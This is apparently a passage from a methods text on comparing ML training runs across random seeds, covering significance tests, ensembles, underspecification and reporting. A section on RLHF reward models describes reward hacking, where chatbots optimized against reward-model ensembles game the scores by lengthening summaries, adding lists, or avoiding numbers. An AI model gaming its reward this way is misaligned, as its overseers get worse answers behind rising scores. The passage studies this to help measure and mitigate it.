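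When only one method's scores were skewed, the Mann-Whitney test often found a difference between methods with equal medians, and it did so more often with more runs. This is an error if the question is whether the medians differ, but not if the question is whether one method wins more than half of the pairings. The test detects the latter, which can happen even when the medians are equal.

A permutation test shuffles the method labels and counts how often the shuffled gap between methods is at least as large as the real one. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than ten runs because of false positives, but these probably came from how their program counted. With two runs per method, at least two of the six possible labelings are always as extreme as the observed one, so a correct p-value cannot fall below 1/3, yet their program often reported a difference. By five runs,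 the program behaved much like the t-test.

### The chance that A beats B

A test of averages can call a trivial difference significant if there are enough runs. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to estimate P(A > B), the probability that one run of A scores higher than one run of B. If both methods have normal scores with the same spread, the difference between two runs has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2, so

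P(A > B) = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ. They propose 0.75 as the smallest improvement worth claiming, because it separated ordinary fluctuation from published improvements in their five tasks. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train both methods k times, in pairs if possible, and record the share of pairs in which A wins.
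2. Bootstrap the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share.
3. Conclude that A is better if the lower limit is above 0.5 and the upper limit is above 0.75.

The condition on the upper limit shows only that the data do not rule out a worthwhile improvement, and a wide interval from a small experiment meets it easily. The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few pairs. If A wins all three of three pairs, it also wins every pair in every resample, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1. Even if the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all three pairs a quarter of the time.

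Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method, which should detect a 0.75 probability that A beats B with 95% power. Their formula is for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in 29 matched pairs uses less of the data, so if A truly wins 75% of pairs, the lower confidence limit exceeds 0.5 only about 83% of the time. By the same formula, detecting a probability of 0.55 takes more than 700 runs per method.

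### Error rates of three decision rules

To compare their rule with common practice, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated pairs of methods using the variances they had measured in the five tasks. They varied the true P(A > B) from 0.4 to 1 and counted two kinds of error: declaring an improvement when A was no better than B, and missing one when P(A > B) was at least 0.75.

| Rule | Runs per method | False positives | Missed improvements |
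|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | 1 | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages against a typical published gain | 50 | under 5% | about 90% |
| Test P(A > B) | 50 | about 5% | about 30% |

If a researcher compared single runs and declared the higher score the winner, A would beat an equally good method half the time. The simulated figures, including the 10% false-positive rate, fit a stricter rule, in which A's run must beat B's by about 2σ, the average size of a published gain. Under that rule, A would be wrongly declared better than an equally good method 8% of the time, and a true lead of 0.95σ would be missed 77% of the time.

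The same threshold explains why the averages did so badly. A method with a true lead of σ beats its competitor in 76% of pairings, but its average over 50 runs will almost never be ahead by the required 2σ, and more runs would make that even less likely. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the fault lies in the threshold, not in the use of averages. An observed gap of only 0.4σ would be enough to pass a t-test on the same 50 runs.

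The probability rule had a miss rate of about 30% even when the simulated researcher tuned each method only once. When the researcher retuned for every run, the rule came close to an ideal rule that uses the true variances.

### Many test episodes are not many runs

All these formulas count independently trained models. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually test each model on many episodes, which are separate attempts at a task, and it is tempting to count those instead. If k models each play m episodes, the average score has a variance of

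σₛ²/k + σₑ²/(km)

where σₛ is the spread between trained models and σₑ the spread between episodes of one model. Extra episodes shrink only the second term.

Suppose five models play 400 episodes each, succeed half the time on average, and have true success rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of their average success rate is 2.5 points. Treating the 2,000 episodes as independent gives 1.1 points, which makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

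The simplest remedy is to average the episodes within each seed and then analyze the seed averages. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system in which a language model writes a program that predicts how a game behaves. The evaluation used ten seeds with three episodes each, so an interval should be calculated from the ten seed averages, not the 30 episodes. The distinction matters because the generated programs vary a lot, and a wrong one can spoil every episode that relies on it. Given the same request 50 times for one game, the language model returned a correct program only 36% of the time.

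*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power grids, uses five seeds with 10 to 50 episodes each. To test significance, it pairs the episodes of two methods by seed and episode number, then randomly flips the signs of the differences. This treats up to 250 pairs as independent, so the result can support a claim about the five trained models but not about the method that produced them. To test a claim about the method, the signs of all the differences from one seed would have to flip together. Five seeds allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The benchmark would need at least six seeds to reach the 5% level with this test.

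Models trained with different seeds sometimes perform so similarly that separating seeds from repeated tests hardly matters. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several ways of teaching a robot arm and measured the spread between models separately from the spread between repeated tests of one model. For a method called ACT, four seeds differed no more than would be expected by chance. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. Finding no difference among four models is weak evidence that a fifth would be the same, so it is still safer to average the repeated tests within each seed.

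### When only one run is affordable

If σ is known from earlier work, a gap between two single runs must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.8σ, to be significant at the 5% level. A true difference must be about 4σ to have an 80% chance of producing a gap that large. With the σ of 0.15 points from Jordan's image classifiers, a gap of 0.4 points between single runs would be enough for significance. With the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for their Greek reasoning model, the gap would have to be 12 points.

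If the baseline takes less compute to train than the new method, a researcher can train the baseline five times and the new method once. For the difference to count as real, the new score must differ from the baseline's average by at least about three times the baseline's estimated standard deviation. This assumes that the new method has the same spread, which the researcher cannot check from a single run.

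A very large effect can be convincing without any estimate of σ. In Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), *The learner who does not learn*, a language model planned sequences of five learning activities for imaginary students. The metric was the average of the activities' separate scores. The researchers fine-tuned the model to raise this metric, using four adapter sizes. Adapter size controls how complex a change the training can make. They trained each version once, without fixing the seed.

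All four versions collapsed, choosing the same options for all five activities on every case tested. The original model had never done this on the 589 training cases. The fine-tuned model also collapsed on all 200 new cases the researchers tested.

The 200 cases do not count as 200 runs, and four runs alone leave room for doubt. If each run had only a 47% chance of collapsing, all four would still collapse 5% of the time. The main claim is strong because the cause is known. A metric that scores activities separately is highest when the best activity is repeated five times, so every training example contained that repetition, and a lucky seed is a poor explanation for a model that learned it.

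The smaller differences in the study lack this support. The model's output layer accounted for 75%, 92%, 89% and 93% of the weight changes at the four adapter sizes. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they cannot separate such differences from the effect of the random starting weights. The same caution applies to the finding that the fine-tuned model gave all 200 students the same kind of thinking task but still varied its other choices. With another seed, the model might have kept variety in different choices.

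The fall in expert ratings, from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5, also comes from a single trained model. Having 31 educators rate the plans makes the ratings of that model more reliable, but doesn't show how much ratings would vary between models trained with different seeds.

One run can also be enough when a claim is not about training. Verma measured how well a small model predicted a larger model's next words; such predictions can be used to generate text faster. Results varied little between prompts or temperature settings, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 percentage points without running a second seed. This reasoning applies to a finished system's performance but, as Verma says, cannot show that a training method gains 2 points. The book retracts an earlier claim that 4-bit weights matched the quality of 16-bit weights, because that claim came from a single seed.

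### Many methods and many datasets

Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.5% per test. Detecting a difference of σ then takes about 27 runs per method instead of 16. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, the correction becomes so strict that, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out, the choice of a winner is partly arbitrary. They recommend highlighting every method that does not differ significantly from the best one.

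With several datasets, one standard approach is to compute each method's average on every dataset and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. The sample size is the number of datasets. Machine-learning papers often use only three to five, and even if one method wins on all five, the smallest possible p-value is 0.06. Bouthillier and colleagues describe an alternative for small collections, which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset after correction for multiple tests. That standard becomes very hard to meet as the number of datasets grows.

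Reinforcement-learning researchers often combine results across tasks instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers drop the best and worst quarter of runs, average the rest, and compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples runs. Several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed under this analysis. Trimming makes the average less sensitive to a few extreme runs but, like dropping failed runs, it can hide how often a method collapses.

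## Seed ensembles and per-seed results as evidence

A researcher who has trained a method from five seeds can average the five scores, keep the best run, or combine the five models into a seed ensemble, which merges their predictions into one. Researchers build seed ensembles to predict better, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, or to get steadier scores for comparing methods.

### Averaging five predictions

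Ensembles of neural networks are decades old, but their use for estimating uncertainty owes much to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their procedure has three main steps:

1. Train M copies of a network on the full training set, each with its own random starting weights and data order. The recommended default is M = 5.
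2. Give each new example to all M networks.
3. Average the probabilities that the networks assign to each class.

Training each network on a bootstrap sample made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and random starting weights and data order already made the networks different enough.

Suppose five classifiers estimate the probability that a shower is gamma radiation as 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The ensemble's probability is their mean, 0.68. Some ensembles take a majority vote instead, which can give a different answer. If three models output 0.45 and two output 0.95, the majority vote classifies the shower as noise, but the mean probability of gamma radiation is 0.65.

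If the first shower is gamma radiation, the ideal prediction is 1. The five models' squared errors average 0.132, while the ensemble's squared error is 0.102. The difference, 0.030, is the variance of the five predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relationship for any number of classes. An ensemble's squared error is therefore never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, though it can be higher than the best member's.

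There is no such guarantee for accuracy, which a majority vote can lower. If five models each independently have a 60% chance of classifying an example correctly, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

### Why more models soon stop helping

Suppose each model's error on a random example has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average error then follows the formula given earlier for the mean of correlated scores, which comes from adding M variances and M(M − 1) covariances and dividing by M²:

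[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With M = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the ensemble's variance is 0.6σ², 40% lower than a single model's. Five more models would reduce it only to 0.55σ², and no number of models could bring it below 0.5σ². This fits an early result from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. As summarized in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they found that five networks clearly improve on one, but going beyond ten adds little.

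Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same limit as an effective number of models, M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), which is how many models with uncorrelated errors would do as well as the ensemble. They also derive the expected variance of the models' predictions around the ensemble's average, which is 0.8(1 − ρ)σ² for M = 5.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the ensemble's error | Disagreement between models | Effective number of models |
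|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² | 1.1 |

The ensemble's variance and the disagreement always add up to σ². If five models agree, their errors are either small or shared. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' outputs alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If every model overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer.

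Models of different types can still share errors. Afrin and Shihab used a pool of models from three families to rate written answers, and a panel of four had an effective size of only about 1.5. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another model's ratings, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

### Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

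A natural way to use an ensemble is to distrust its prediction when the members disagree. Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement gives information that a single model lacks. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which splits into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of single models + disagreement

For the shower with an average probability of 0.68, the total uncertainty is 0.435, of which 0.376 is already present in the single models' predictions and 0.059 comes from disagreement between the models.

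Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar images. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but disagreement was nearly the same for both kinds when single models were equally uncertain about the images. Disagreement therefore gave almost no warning that an image was unfamiliar beyond what a single model's uncertainty already gave.

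Ensembles can still estimate uncertainty well. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensemble did as well as or better than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one trained network several times with different units switched off, but the ensemble received about five times as much training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the best practical method for large models, and that an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as training one.

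### Five models against one

Suppose a paper compares an ensemble of five models from a new method with one model from an older method. If the two methods are equally good and the errors of any two models in the ensemble have a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble's squared error will be 40% lower than the single model's. The whole difference comes from averaging, which would help the older method just as much.

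A matched comparison can take several forms:

- Both methods get an ensemble of five.
- The ensemble competes with one larger model that takes as much computation to train and run.
- The ensemble competes with the best of five runs of the older method, chosen on validation data. This matches the training runs, but the ensemble still takes five times as much computation to use.

The last comparison can favor the ensemble even when the methods are equal. If all runs are equally good, as with Jordan's image classifiers, choosing the best one gains almost nothing, but averaging their predictions can still help if the runs make different mistakes.

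Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network, chosen to match the ensemble's performance rather than its computation. Both had a Brier score, a measure of squared error, of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single small network for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

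A larger comparison used 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. A single model's performance on images similar to its training data largely predicts its performance on images that differ from them. Ensembles followed the same pattern, so they were no more robust than equally good single models. Abe and colleagues concluded that a suitable larger model could match every benefit they found from ensembling. They still recommend ensembles as a simple way to improve a network, because finding and training that larger model can be difficult. Their experiments do not show which option takes less computation.

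Even when both methods get five models, the result may not apply to single runs. Suppose the errors of method A's models have a variance of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while those of method B's models have a variance of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5. A has the lower variance with one model each, but averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.84 for A and 0.66 for B. The ensemble comparison therefore suits a team that will deploy ensembles, but not one that will deploy a single model.

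### What one ensemble score hides

Ensemble scores usually vary less than single-run scores, which makes them attractive for comparing methods that perform similarly. They still vary, because new seeds would produce a different ensemble and score. A single ensemble score doesn't measure that variation, however many models the ensemble contains. Measuring it directly with five separate ensembles of five models each takes 25 training runs.

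Abe and colleagues reduced the training needed by training five networks of each type and leaving out one at a time to make five ensembles of four. Any two of these ensembles share three members, so they differ less than independent ensembles would. For a simple average of four numbers, the overlap halves the standard deviation across ensembles. A small spread between overlapping ensembles is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble of new models would score the same.

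Averaging can also hide failed runs. Suppose one of five classifiers collapses during training and gives every shower a probability of 50%. The other four still determine every prediction, so the ensemble may score well. But if each user trains only one model, as with the email filter discussed earlier, a fifth of users could get a useless one. Publishing the five separate scores would reveal the failure without further training.

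### Reward models that differ only by seed

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. If the chatbot is optimized too hard for these scores, it can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking or overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if the models make different mistakes.

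Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the data order. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. It labeled the training pairs, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between people. They tried three ways to combine the scores:

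- take the mean
- take the lowest score
- take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance

Suppose the five models give answer X scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and give answer Y 2.5 each. X has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of the 7, which may be one model's large error. Y ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2, and by mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the reward models picked the best. Ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules showed none. When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model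 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These experiments compared ensembles of five reward models with a single model the size of one member, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning five copies takes much less computation than pretraining a larger model. They also found that ensembles helped at all three reward-model sizes they tested, including the largest.

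### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Reward models that share a pretrained network may also share its mistakes. To test this in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model from five seeds and fine-tuned each version from five more, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

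The reward models differed much more when choosing the best of many answers. Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Each model also scored its own choices too high, and models with the same pretraining seed shared much of that error.

The researchers then measured how often summaries picked by the reward models beat those of the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model.

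| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Changing the pretraining seed probably lowers ρ in the variance formula more than changing the fine-tuning seed does. The pretraining seed also determined which text each model was trained on, so the difference does not come from starting weights alone. The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles and may have made the same mistakes. A second judge, a language model not trained on those preferences, also preferred the summaries chosen with different pretraining seeds, but its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on a chatbot task.

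Even an ensemble of reward models pretrained from five different seeds did not prevent reward hacking. When the researchers trained the summarizer against the ensemble, its summaries roughly doubled in length. A summarizer rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter texts with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so averaging could not remove the shared error.

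The two groups also disagree about cautious scoring rules. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people and found little difference between the rules, with the mean usually best or close to it. In a more recent test, Afrin and Shihab had five existing models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8, and no other rule was clearly better than the mean. Cautious rules may therefore have done much better in Coste and colleagues' experiments because the labels were noisy and the reward models small.

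Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a reward model's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For answer X above, a β of 1 gives 2.2, still below Y's 2.5. Subtracting a multiple of the variance approximates this formula, but can do so poorly when scores differ widely. For X it gives 1, which is lower than any of the five scores.

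### Cheaper ensembles and other recent alternatives

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes full ensembles as requiring too much computation for large language models that need new scores throughout training. One alternative is to share most of the network and duplicate only its last layer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. Sharing layers reduces computation, but it makes the output layers likely to make the same mistakes.

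*RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. No method was best in every setting. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most, and methods that kept the pretrained network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained to judge answers. The paper evaluated the uncertainty estimates but did not test whether they prevent reward hacking.

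### Equal averages, different failure rates

Per-seed scores can reveal differences that a mean and standard deviation hide. Consider two invented methods with ten runs each.

| Method | Scores of the ten runs, sorted | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| C | 71, 72, 75, 77, 78, 82, 83, 85, 88, 89 | 80.0 ± 6.4 |
| D | 62, 81, 81, 81, 82, 82, 82, 83, 83, 83 | 80.0 ± 6.4 |

C's scores ranged from 71 to 89 across its runs. Nine of D's ten runs scored between 81 and 83, and the tenth scored 62. If any score under 70 counts as a failure, none of C's runs failed and one of D's did.

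A paper that reported only "80.0 ± 6.4" for each method would make them look the same. A user who trains once will probably do better with D but risks a failure. A team that trains ten models and keeps the best would prefer C, whose top run scored 89 against D's 83. If D's failures have a recognizable cause, fixing it could raise D's average to about 82 and nearly eliminate the spread, while no similar problem is obvious from C's scores.

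Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a method fails 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance of seeing no failures in three runs and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. C had no failures in ten runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit.

### Runs that tie on the benchmark

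Seeds can differ in important ways that even a complete list of benchmark scores doesn't show. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began with the same pretrained network and differed only in data order and the starting weights of the last layer. On MNLI, the standard benchmark for the task, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples.

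The researchers then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, which fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, depending on the seed. Even the best model was only 16 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had not fully learned the distinction.

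The runs also seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs relying on the word-overlap shortcut and those making some use of grammar lie in separate low-error regions, or basins. The average HANS score of all 100 runs would describe neither group well. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score would not reliably avoid the shortcut, because all the runs have nearly the same MNLI score. Selecting runs that use grammar would require validation examples on which the shortcut fails.

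*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces do reliably well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The benchmark then doesn't determine which of several possible behaviors the model will learn. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models are another example, since they are nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data but choose differently among new answers.

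All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs started from the same pretrained network, so they don't show how much results vary with the pretraining seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT pretrained from different seeds, so researchers can check whether a finding holds for BERT's design in general or only for the original model. It also introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty that accounts for the choice of pretraining seed. *PolyPythias*, described earlier, provides a similar collection of newer language models.

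### When unwanted behavior depends on the seed

Seeds may also affect how a language model exploits its reward. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate chatbot against each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the reward models, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. The other two did not produce the same rise. A developer who trained only one chatbot could therefore have seen strong reward hacking of this kind or missed it.

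The reward model's seed may not be the only cause, because reinforcement learning also involves random choices. Separating the two effects would require training several chatbots against each reward model. Long lists are a mild problem, and the experiment did not measure whether more dangerous behavior varies in the same way.

In safety testing, showing that a training method removes a harmful behavior requires several training runs, because one well-behaved model may be luck. Averages are also less useful here, since a model that often gives dangerous advice matters more than the mean, even if the other nine models never do.

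### What papers report now

Surveys suggest that many papers do not give readers enough information to see how results differ between seeds. In Bethard's count, 24 of the 85 papers used a single fixed seed. Yuan and Zobel write that many recent papers train from several seeds but report only the average. They add that researchers have treated differences in F1 score of less than 0.02 as improvements, although most of the transformers Yuan and Zobel tested varied far more than that between seeds.

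Seeds also cause problems in software testing. Yuan and Zobel cite a 2022 study in which Dutta and colleagues examined 114 machine-learning projects and found more than 400 tests that failed when the seed changed. Most of these failures remained unresolved.

Leech and colleagues list single-run scores without error bars as a questionable practice, and classify it as something researchers do not do by accident. That seems too harsh, since a team may be able to afford only one run, and a single score is not misleading if it is honestly reported as coming from one run. They also argue that honest and detailed reporting would fix most of the problems they list, but warn that readers cannot make sense of hundreds of pages of supplementary results. Per-seed scores avoid that problem because two methods with ten runs each need only 20 numbers.

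Conference rules have encouraged better reporting without requiring it. In 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist that asked authors whether they had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. But authors can answer yes to such a question without making clear what their error bars represent.

Ferrer and colleagues recommend resampling the test set for each seed and pooling all the resulting scores into one interval. The interval includes variation from both the seeds and the test set, but it describes where the score of a single new run is likely to fall, not how precisely the experiment measured the method's mean. Adding more seeds will not shrink it towards zero. A reader who mistakes it for the uncertainty of the mean will think the experiment less precise than it was.

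### What a paper should state

- What varied between runs, such as the data split, starting weights, data order, hyperparameter search or sampled answers, and what stayed fixed.
- How many runs each method had, including tuning runs and failures. For ensembles, the paper should also give the number of models in each and the number of separately trained ensembles.
- The rule for choosing, combining or excluding runs, and the data used to apply it.
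- The score of every run, with validation and test scores side by side if validation data decided which run to keep.
- What the error bar shows (a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval) and whether it covers variation between seeds, test examples or both.
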